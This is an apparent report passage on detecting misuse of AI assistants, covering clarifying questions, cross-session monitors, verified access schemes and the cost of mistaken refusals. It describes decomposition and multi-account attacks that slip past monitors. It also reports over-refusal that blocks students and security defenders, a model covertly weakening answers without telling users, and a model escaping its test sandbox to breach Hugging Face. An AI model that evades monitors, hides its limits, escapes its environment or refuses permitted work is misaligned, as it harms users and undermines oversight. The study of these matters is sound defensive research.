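Google (2025) reported that attackers had posed as students and researchers to get restricted information out of AI models, so a claim to be a student is weak evidence of innocence. CarryOnBench found that a harmless explanation improved the replies more than any other kind of message, which gives attackers a reason to make such claims.

Graded questions work better in a clinic, where a patient who wants help has a reason to answer truthfully. One professional told Tang and colleagues that when she assesses a suicidal patient, she asks in turn whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has tried before. With each yes, she becomes more concerned and considers more help. An extractor has a reason to lie, because an honest answer would end the conversation.

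In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether telling models to clarify first makes them more discerning. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of standing instruction. The share of replies that asked for clarification rose from 32.3% to 47.4% when the instructions told models to resolve unclear requests before answering.

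To measure how well the models separated safe requests from unsafe ones, the researchers used d′, a score that is higher when a model refuses many unsafe requests and few safe ones. It averaged 2.28 under instructions to clarify and 2.46 under instructions to answer directly. A model that refuses half of unsafe requests would refuse about 1.1% of safe ones at the first score and 0.7% at the second. The models were therefore slightly worse at separating the requests when instructed to clarify.

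The scoring may partly explain the result. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as catching an unsafe request, so a model that responded with a question scored no better than one that complied. No one answered the models' questions, so the experiment could not show how useful the answers would have been. It does suggest that telling a model to ask more questions will not make it better at deciding what to refuse.

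### Questions that shape the answer

A question can still help when the assistant uses the reply to decide what to include in its answer. In the wallet example, the assistant could ask what the site needs to remember about each visitor. If the developer replies that it needs to recognise returning visitors, the assistant can explain how to do that with the public address. The fraudster would get the same explanation if he gave the same reply, so the assistant doesn't have to judge which of them is honest.

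The same approach works for many dangerous subjects. Someone revising for a pharmacology exam needs to know how a poison acts on the body and how doctors treat it, but not how to obtain it unnoticed or hide it in food. An extractor who claims to be revising gets an answer suited to revision. To get more, he has to claim a purpose that requires more, and fewer purposes fit. Many of the purposes that do belong to professionals whose credentials a company can check.

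The wording of the question therefore matters. An extractor can answer "Is this for a course or for research?" by picking either option. "What do you already have, and which part isn't working?" is harder to answer without having done some of the work, and it gets more useful information from a real student or programmer. An extractor with a real project underway could answer it too, but the reply would show the assistant what kind of help they wanted.

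An assistant can also deal with ambiguity without waiting for a reply. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model that lists the possible meanings of a request and answers each one. The paper notes that this would combine well with a multiple-choice question about which one the user meant. Such a combination is convenient when the ambiguity is innocent. If the request is suspicious, the assistant could answer only the harmless readings, but an extractor who saw a list of approved purposes would know which one to pick.

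Asking questions can also make legitimate users less likely to notice errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people were least likely to notice violations of their requirements in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked them about. They may have assumed that the assistant had got those parts right. The paper suggests that systems should check such parts more carefully themselves. Otherwise, a programmer who has just explained what a function should do could accept a faulty version of it, and a chemistry student could accept a faulty calculation.

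Asking users their purpose is least useful when an honest user needs the dangerous content itself. A security tester and a criminal can both say they need working attack code for a security test, so the assistant needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell them apart.

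## Tracking users across sessions and verifying who they are

The nearest evidence outside a conversation is often in the user's other conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company had banned, describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user asked Claude to find suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. But the user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, which an ordinary importer would have no reason to do.

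### Keeping the most worrying requests

*Stateful monitoring* keeps a record of a user's requests across separate conversations. The simplest kind rereads the last few dozen requests whenever a new one arrives, so it misses anything older. In the 2025 paper that used the Las Vegas case as its example, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps the most worrying requests instead of the most recent.

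A small safety classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks. The monitor saves up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, sorts them by score, highest first, and passes them to a language model that evaluates them together. If the language model classifies the user as pursuing something harmful, the monitor refuses all of the user's later requests.

The researchers measured how well this worked with the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of harmful users a monitor catches against the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful user scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

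Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 when it judged requests separately and 0.86 when it judged saved requests together. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order fell from about three in ten to about one in seven. A much smaller judge, a version of Llama Guard trained on the same kind of attack, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Combining scattered clues seems to take a capable model, so a current model might do better than Llama-3-70B, which dates from 2024.

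A monitor can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms. In one of Pramod and colleagues' tests, 12 of 14 monitors had an AUC above 0.90, but two families of monitors gave the highest possible suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of harmless records. Any threshold that let these monitors flag anything would also flag those harmless records.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues simulated their users, each as a set of 10 to 400 test requests. The harmful users' requests came from splitting up questions that a cautious model refused, and the harmless users' requests came from splitting up questions on similar subjects that it answered. The harmless users are therefore reasonable hard negatives. But "harmful" here means only that a model refused the original question, and a toxicologist could easily ask such questions.

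Saving only the worst requests creates another problem for her. Suppose 370 of her 400 requests concern lecture slides, exam marking and a conference talk, and 30 concern poisons. The monitor discards the 370 that suggest she teaches toxicology and judges her on the other 30. It is designed this way because an extractor can easily send harmless requests to look respectable. Even so, mixing ordinary requests into the record weakens the monitor, and it significantly raised the false-alarm rate of every classifier that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried.

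### When many honest users share a topic

If an extractor uses several accounts, the record of any one of them is incomplete. To catch the extractor, a monitor has to link requests from accounts that appear unrelated, and it will sometimes link unrelated people by mistake.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links similar requests. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. A second program then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar requests getting similar numbers, and adds the request to the nearest existing group. If the request is fairly suspicious, or if the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. The system adds almost no delay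 to about 99% of requests.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The advantage was larger at a ratio of ten to one, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The scoring was also generous, because refusing any one of an attack's many requests counted as catching it.

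The monitor's suspicion level rose as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, its flag rate rose over the first few thousand words and then levelled off, which fits the earlier point that extra turns often add little evidence.

The harmful tasks in this test were capture-the-flag exercises, where players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues treated them as forbidden for the experiment but do not claim that assistants should refuse them. Security courses set the same kind of exercise. Thirty students working on one assignment would send closely related requests from thirty accounts, which is roughly the pattern the monitor looks for. The harmless traffic in the test came from coding and web-browsing tasks, so the 1.47% does not measure how often the monitor would block such a class.

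A related fault in an early version caused many false alarms. Ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory for too long, so each new user who raised the topic came under suspicion because of what earlier users had asked. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the judge only the most suspicious examples.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the company has only the text of a request and doesn't know who sent it. They trained a model to place the pieces of one harmful task close together even when the pieces look unrelated. The system blocks a new request if it falls close enough to a single earlier one, so an honest user's request can be blocked because of something a stranger asked. When the researchers required three matches instead of one, the share of harmful tasks caught fell from 77% to 51%.

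According to the paper, such aggressive grouping can mistake honest users with related interests for coordinated attackers. To prevent this, TwinGate adds a second model that compares only the literal meaning of requests. If a new request nearly repeats an old one, the system reuses its earlier decision instead of searching for a pattern. Without this step, a thousand students asking the same homework question might form a cluster and look like an attack.

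TwinGate blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, while a monitor that reread a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10%. But most of the harmless requests came from general collections of questions and instructions, not from chemistry or security students. The researchers also removed duplicates from the test, so it could not show what happens when TwinGate wrongly blocks a homework question and then blocks it for everyone else who asks.

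### Testing with honest users who need the same thing

Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, later led a much harder test of such monitors. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on honest users who need exactly the same pieces of help as an attacker. The researchers built 91 computing tasks that models refuse, identified the 365 pieces of functionality they require, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for those same pieces. An acceptable monitor could refuse at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

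None of the ten policies tested stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task that were new to the monitors, every monitor that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. An adapted version of TwinGate avoided blocking the matched requests only at settings where it blocked either nothing at all or 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

Five of eight scoring methods were very good at recognising when a request would supply one of the 365 pieces, so poor understanding of the requests was not the main cause. But they could not tell whether the answer would go to an attacker or an honest user. Across 1,381 settings, a monitor was typically only 1.03 times as likely to block an attacker's request as a matched honest one. This likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 was measured, whereas the login example was hypothetical.

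The outcome depends heavily on how honest users are grouped. Suppose a monitor can identify exactly what each request provides. If honest requests for the same thing keep coming from the same recognisable users, such as one company's security team, the monitor could stop every first attempt while refusing only about 0.8% of the matched requests. If each honest request comes from an unfamiliar user, it would have to refuse about 17.5% to do the same. This is bad for students, because a student who signs up a week before an exam has no more history than an attacker who has just opened an account.

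Even the favourable result does not last when attackers can try again. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a company needs further evidence or constraints, such as reliable identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or permission limited to particular uses. They acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy.

The test was limited to synthetic computing tasks, and the researchers chose how common the matched honest requests were. Some monitors did better on the first attempt when these requests were scarcer, so the result is most relevant to skills that many honest people need, including much of what students and programmers ask about.

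### Five groups of biology users

Anthropic's report shows what a company can find when it has both long records and human investigators. It presents five cases from biology, some involving a single researcher and others a service with many customers. The company withheld names and locations because the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if identified. The table lists what they were studying separately from what they were hiding.

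| Subject | Concern about the research | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform hid its users' location and the content of their requests, and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' models |
| Bird flu | Plans to study how the virus adapts to mammals | The researcher hid their location and used an anonymous email address |
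| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A grant application about genes that disable immune defences | A reseller hid more than a dozen customers behind one account |
| Animal venoms | A program that could design either painkillers or paralysing molecules | The researcher hid their location |
| Toxins | Redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The researcher hid their location and had Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

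Nobody could tell from the research alone what the users wanted. Work on a more dangerous bird flu might help scientists recognise a natural outbreak early. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

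Anthropic's automated filter reacted differently to the five cases. It blocked the chikungunya requests and confined the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models. It did not block the orthopoxvirus application and largely ignored the work on venoms and toxins. The company says this was by design, because the filter exists to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and people examined them in detail. Few automated monitors will ever have that much evidence. Even so, Anthropic says of the scientists in its five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and adds that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical subjects. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz also reports that the company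 could not determine whether the research was legitimate, but calls the cases "potential plots", which is stronger than the evidence supports.

Even knowing what a scientist intended might not be enough. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them its purpose. If one of them had honestly explained why they wanted help, the answer would have been falsely reassuring.

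The report also mentions roughly 35 research efforts that Anthropic found in 30 days of activity. The company had searched only activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It describes most of the efforts as ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

### What concealment adds

Concealment looks like better evidence of intent than an ambiguous experiment, but its value depends on what the user hides and from whom.

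Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so anyone there who wants to use it has to disguise their location, whether they are designing a weapon or correcting their English. In another case in the report, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was building software for armed drones and had evaded the regional block. Eight of the accounts did only ordinary freelance work. So among users in a blocked country, a hidden location is about as likely for a harmless user as for a harmful one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). It proves only that the user broke Anthropic's rules.

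Sending blocked requests to another company's model is more suggestive, since it shows that the user knows about the safeguards and wants to get past them. But honest virologists who kept running into false alarms would also want to get past them. When the chikungunya platform's developer had Claude write much of the code for this feature, they described it as a remedy for over-refusal, which may have been true for some customers.

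The vague progress reports are harder to explain by location or impatience, because the researcher was hiding what the work was about. The papers from the chikungunya project similarly emphasised what the altered virus had lost instead of what it had gained. Scientists sometimes have innocent reasons to write this way, such as unpublished results or official secrecy, but fewer honest users would need to.

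Anthropic began investigating the chikungunya case because the filter had blocked a worrying request and the grant application showed that the work would take place at a military research institute. Either fact alone would have been weaker evidence, and a monitor that judged only the science would have missed the military connection.

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers' accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to decide what they intended. That is a workable way to enforce a rule, but it doesn't help with an honest-looking user in a permitted country.

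The orthopoxvirus case also shows a weakness in stateful monitoring. Within days, one account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom spent about an hour on the grant application. A monitor that saved the account's 30 most worrying requests would have judged all those customers as one person.

### What verified access checks

Verified access adds evidence that a user cannot supply by typing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the legitimate users who ask a certain virology question could prove that they work at a suitable laboratory, and that 1% of extractors could. Such proof would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05, dividing the odds of extraction by 20. Lack of proof would multiply the odds by only about 1.2, because most legitimate users would lack it too.

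According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's most capable model for security and biology is available to vetted organisations through verification programmes. Security teams can also apply for stronger capabilities on some of its other models. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The safeguards against cyberattacks would stay on, so these researchers would not also get help with hacking.

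OpenAI has a scheme for security work, now also called Daybreak, that accepts both individuals and organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says reviewers may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it wants to do. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approval is not automatic, and individual applicants must be at least 18.

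OpenAI's cybersecurity program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who give more evidence that they defend computer systems. Individuals must now pass a government ID check and the kind of know-your-customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

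They also need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new requirements. An ID check shows who opened an account, and the key makes the account harder to steal or share. A verified identity and a long record are of little use as evidence if many other people secretly use the account.

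With verified access, a company could give a toxicologist the complete answer she needs about a poison and still withhold it from strangers.

### Who the checks leave out

Many legitimate users have no credentials to show. A student may not have a job title, an independent researcher may not have an institution, and a small college may have nobody to complete an application. Early access to Mythos went mainly to established organisations and left out most countries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the programme began with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms, and then expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

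OpenAI lets individuals apply, and people who do not meet the security-key requirement keep ordinary access to ChatGPT, which is much better than banning them. But a 17-year-old who enters hacking competitions cannot qualify, and an adult beginner may struggle to show how they would strengthen cybersecurity. Ordinary access is enough for most coursework, though not for legitimate work that needs what the filters on ordinary models block.

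A fairer scheme would accept other kinds of evidence. For example, a lecturer could vouch for a class, and the company could give the students access to only the material the course needs, and only while the course runs. The company would then be less likely to mistake thirty students with related questions for an attack. Someone would still have to verify the lecturer, so the burden of proof would shift from the students to the lecturer.

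### The cost of keeping records

Privacy is a harder objection because what makes long records useful also makes them intrusive. The chikungunya platform used a service that keeps no user data, which hid the content of its requests. Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biology safely requires some data retention, along with evidence about accounts and institutions. Yet a hospital or a company with unpublished research may have legitimate reasons to want a service that keeps no records.

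Anthropic also says in the report that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude that are valuable for defending against threats, and it hopes that sharing its insights will help governments. That is a sensible use of evidence about a weapons programme, but an honest scientist whose work only resembles one could have similar secrets read and passed on.

Companies can make tracking and verification less intrusive. TwinGate stores numerical representations of requests instead of relying on a readable transcript, though these can still reveal something about the original text. Sun, Li and colleagues found that it remained effective when it could store only a quarter of the requests it received. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let a user prove one fact, such as employment at a laboratory, without giving a name. But credentials that reveal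 less are also less useful for connecting an account with a user the company has already banned.

### Credentials and intent

The five biology cases are also evidence against relying on credentials. The researchers were working scientists, and the one studying bird flu had what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. They would have passed a check that verified only that they were real scientists. Checking the institution might have stopped the chikungunya project, but only by refusing civilian scientists because of where they worked.

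Anthropic nevertheless argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The best reason is that verification can make a ban last. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. Someone who has shown a passport and registered a physical key would find it harder to return under a new identity, and would know that any misuse could be traced to them.

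This deters people who have a career or their freedom to lose. It would probably have done little to deter Livelsberger, who killed himself in the attack.

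## What mistaken refusals cost students and professionals

Few students have verified access, and many professionals who work on sensitive subjects also lack it. Those without it use assistants with the ordinary filters on, which refuse some of their legitimate requests. Researchers know roughly how often models refuse harmless questions asked one at a time. They know much less about refusals in the middle of a conversation, and very little about what people do after being refused.

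### Tests built from single questions

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by writing harmless questions that look dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. XSTest and OR-Bench, two well-known early tests, focus on single questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the XSTest approach to 340 safe prompts of 12 types, including a prompt about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. The researchers judged the replies by hand. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, fully or partly refused 3.9% of the prompts, and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Two specialised models, one for images and one for code, refused more than a fifth. All four answered every request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of the nerve gas sarin.

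A good score on such a test is weak evidence about long conversations. Because each question is asked on its own, the test cannot show whether a model becomes more likely to refuse as alarming words accumulate, or loses track of a purpose the user gave at the start. Counting refusals also treats them all as equally harmful. A chemistry student whose first question is refused can look the answer up, but a refusal at her ninth may leave her with a half-finished calculation that depends on the previous eight answers.

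Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote a second test, MS-XSB, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario. In one scenario, a user learning German wants sentences translated, the first of which asks how to buy weapons on the dark web. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns but only 56% over all twenty, which implies about 51% over the last fifteen. The rate for Qwen2-VL, the image model, fell from just under 40% to 27%.

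These rates are not comparable with the single-question results, since many of the MS-XSB prompts would be unsafe outside their scenarios. The test's design probably contributed to the decline. The model received the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it received only the new prompt and up to four of its own latest replies, so by turn 20 it no longer had the sentence explaining that the user was learning German. An assistant that kept the whole conversation would probably do better. The result may better reflect what happens when a user pastes part of an old conversation into a new chat and forgets to repeat the purpose.

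The twenty prompts are also independent of one another, so they do not resemble a conversation in which someone follows up on answers. Shen and colleagues' harmless dialogues come closer because each question followed up on the previous answer. TurnGate cut off 16.6% of those dialogues.

### Harmless requests in the grey area

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a larger test. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Reflection tested it on 1,500 conversations written by people, 100 for each of 15 kinds of harm, from copyright violations to biological weapons. Human reviewers sorted each request into one of four levels.

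| Request | What Beam did |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answered 87.7% |
| Harmless, but in a grey area | Answered 70.8% |
| Harmful, in a grey area | Refused or redirected 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refused or redirected 94.7% |

Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests overall. Reflection defines a harmless grey-area request as one that is plausibly legitimate but may call for limited detail, safety advice or professional oversight. Much ordinary work in toxicology, security testing and addiction treatment fits this description, so people in those fields can probably expect an answer rate closer to the 70.8% for harmless grey-area requests.

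If a researcher asks five grey-area questions in a row, and each has an independent 29.2% chance of failing, she has an 82% chance of at least one failure. The chance is 48% for someone whose five questions are all clearly harmless. Both chances are lower if failures cluster on the same people, as false alarms probably do.

A refusal in the grey area is also weaker evidence that something was wrong with the request. Beam was almost eight times as likely to refuse a clearly harmful request as a clearly harmless one. In the grey area, it was only about three times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one.

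The scoring may make Beam look more helpful than it was. Reflection counted a request as answered even if the reply was partial or general, and it also counted clarifying questions in Beam's favour. If a toxicologist asked for a dose and received a general account of the poison, that request would count toward the 70.8%. But every multi-turn conversation in the test contains at least one harmful request, so Beam may have turned away some harmless requests after a harmful one, when some wariness is reasonable. The test has no long, wholly innocent conversations, so it doesn't measure how often Beam would interrupt one.

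Most users would hardly notice mistaken refusals. Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, and redirected 1.1%. It also answered 97.2% of 144 harmless science questions in BioTIER, a test of how models handle requests about biology.

BioTIER shows how a benchmark can hide some of the harm to professionals by scoring refusals of legitimate research requests as correct. It includes 149 requests about what Reflection calls "legitimate but exploitable research", and a model scores a point for refusing each one because the policy behind the test is meant for general users. Beam refused 67.3% of them. Refusing a virologist who has no special access but whose daily work falls into this group would not count as over-refusal.

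### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use, but added filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival). When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also admitted that the filters were too broad. For the time being, they diverted most biology and chemistry requests.

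The 5% includes correct flags, so the share of sessions with a mistaken flag must have been lower. It is also an average over all users, so a historian might never have seen the notice, while a chemistry student would have seen it most times she asked about her subject.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals were counted as wrong answers. The filters must have stopped around four in ten questions. GPQA also covers physics, which the filters did not target, so the share in chemistry and biology was probably higher.

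An answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than none. On another test in the same article, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap of about five points is only a rough estimate of what users lost.

Another restriction took effect without notifying users when it was applied. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model deliberately weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way.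 Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of research into Alzheimer's disease. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

A hidden restriction can waste more time than an open refusal. A programmer who gets a poor suggestion from a model she doesn't know is restricted will look for the fault in her own code, perhaps for hours. Although only 0.03% of traffic was restricted, nobody working on AI could tell whether a particular answer was affected.

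Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter before loosening it. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's filters and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access to the model, trained a new filter and restored access on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often.

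In August, Anthropic cut blocks for biology users by 85%. It said people would notice the change on everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results or learning about biology for a course. The filters had evidently been blocking people who wanted to understand a blood test.

Fable 5.1, a later version, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. But it is also better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin and expects its filters to keep blocking some harmless uses.

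### A security team locked out of its own investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off when the model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the security team asked leading commercial models to help analyse the log, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on the company's own hardware.

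*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models that failed were Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, passing flagged requests from Fable to Opus, as Anthropic does, would not have helped, because Opus was blocked too.

The security team and an attacker might paste the same commands, but they need different answers. The team wanted a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, most of which an attacker already knows about his own attack. A monitor that judged the drafted answers, as TurnGate does, might have allowed much of the team's work, although nobody has tested such a monitor on a case like this.

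Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, used the incident in August to illustrate what it calls the "safety penalty", the friction defenders face when a model won't take apart malware or explain a working exploit. Analysts then have to do the work by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

Talos also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. That is plausible, since the team had to try one set of models, fail and set up another. But Hugging Face reports no delay. It says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that using its own hardware also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

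Hugging Face had the skills and the machines to switch models in the middle of an emergency because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital or a town council under attack probably has neither, which is the better point in the Talos article. Talos suggests several remedies, including automatically sending refused requests to a second model and sharing a model that a whole industry pays for. Each would take time and money to set up before an attack.

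There is little evidence on how often this happens to defenders. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news story about the Talos article, mentions a study in which models refused legitimate defensive requests noticeably more often when the requests contained sensitive terms, but it gives no figures. Cisco Talos advises organisations to start by measuring their own refusal rates, which suggests that many don't know them.

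### What people lose

These cases involve several kinds of loss, with evidence of very different quality.

| Loss | Evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers | Lower scores for Fable 5 when its filters intervened | Measured, but on test questions instead of real work |
| Time | The claimed delay at Hugging Face, and the manual work that Cisco Talos describes | Asserted, with no hours or days attached |
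| Abandoned work | None of these studies followed users after a refusal | Unmeasured |
| A move to less guarded tools | Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 | Documented in individual cases, with no rate |
| Worse defence against attacks | The argument by Cisco Talos that refusals favour attackers | Asserted. Hugging Face still removed the intruder |
| Extra difficulty for novices | Yuan and colleagues' experiments with rewording | The effect of wording is measured, but not who suffers from it |

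A move to less guarded tools can be permanent. SC Media quotes a security professional named Krell, of the firm Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails "increasingly block legitimate analysis". According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 has no filter that blocks cybersecurity requests. Krell therefore misses out on the newer models' abilities, and Anthropic loses whatever protection its newer safeguards would have added. When a user switches to a model on private hardware, the company can no longer see the requests. If enough legitimate users leave the guarded model and extractors stay, extractors will make up a larger share of its users.

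Abandoned work may be the largest loss for students, and it is the hardest to see. A student who wanted to know why a particular poison stops the heart can drop the question, whereas a security team with an intruder on its servers has to find another way. If she protests instead, she is likely to get a less useful reply, as Zheng and colleagues found. A benchmark would not capture either reaction.

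Some experimental evidence supports the claim that novices face this difficulty. Yuan and colleagues had a language model reword prompts to avoid words that tend to trigger refusals, while keeping the meaning. Compliance with safe prompts rose from 86.8% to 97.5% for Llama-2-13B and from 91.6% to 98.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since only the wording had changed, the earlier refusals were due to phrasing.

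Experts are more likely to know the neutral phrasing. A pharmacologist would ask about a drug's "therapeutic index", the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one, while a first-year student might ask how much would kill someone. Beginners therefore very likely get more refusals, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare them with experts. Rewording also helps extractors. In the experiment, compliance with unsafe prompts rose by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points across the four models.

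### The case for accepting false alarms

Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that its filters block legitimate work. It deliberately sets them to stop requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Someone who gets just past the edge of the filter will usually reach only something harmless, because the dangerous material lies further in. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and says it did so to make the model's other abilities widely available.

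Answering a request that should have been refused could do very great harm. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that the same model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. If helping one such actor is bad enough, a filter can be wrong about nearly everyone it stops and still be worth having. This argument is strong for requests that might help someone make a virus more dangerous.

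However, it covers only some of the refusals in this section. Four of the 15 subjects in Reflection's test are biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, and cyberattacks. Others include copyright, fraud and adult sexual content. The 70.8% is an average over all 15, so it is unclear how many of the failed requests involved a possible catastrophe.

A block also has to prevent something. The stricter cybersecurity filter of July is a poor example of one that does, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate the same exploit. Programmers therefore put up with more interruptions so that Fable 5 would withhold help that they, and any attacker, could get elsewhere. Anthropic could answer that a small gap in the filter might lead to a larger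 one. That may be true, but the filter's clearest benefit was to address the government's concern, after which users got the model back.

In cybersecurity, mistakenly refusing to help a defender can let an attack succeed. The choice is then no longer between annoying a user and risking a catastrophe, because both refusing and answering can cause serious harm. How much harm refusals cause depends on whether they weaken defence, which nobody has measured. Refusals could also cause serious harm in biology if filters slowed work on vaccines or treatments, though the complaints about Fable 5 do not include a documented case of that.

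Some of the burden on users was avoidable, at least in hindsight. Anthropic removed most of the biology diversions within two months and still considered the model safe to offer, so those diversions were evidently not needed for safety in the long run. But building a narrower filter takes time, and the company had said from the start that it wanted to release the model quickly and refine the filters afterwards.

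Reflection also found that over-refusal depends on how a developer trains a model. During one stage of safety training, Beam's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage restored most of the lost compliance but lost about half of the gain in refusals. In an earlier experiment, the company did safety training with a model about five times larger on the same data. Over-refusals fell by almost half, and the score on harmful requests dropped by only 3.1%.

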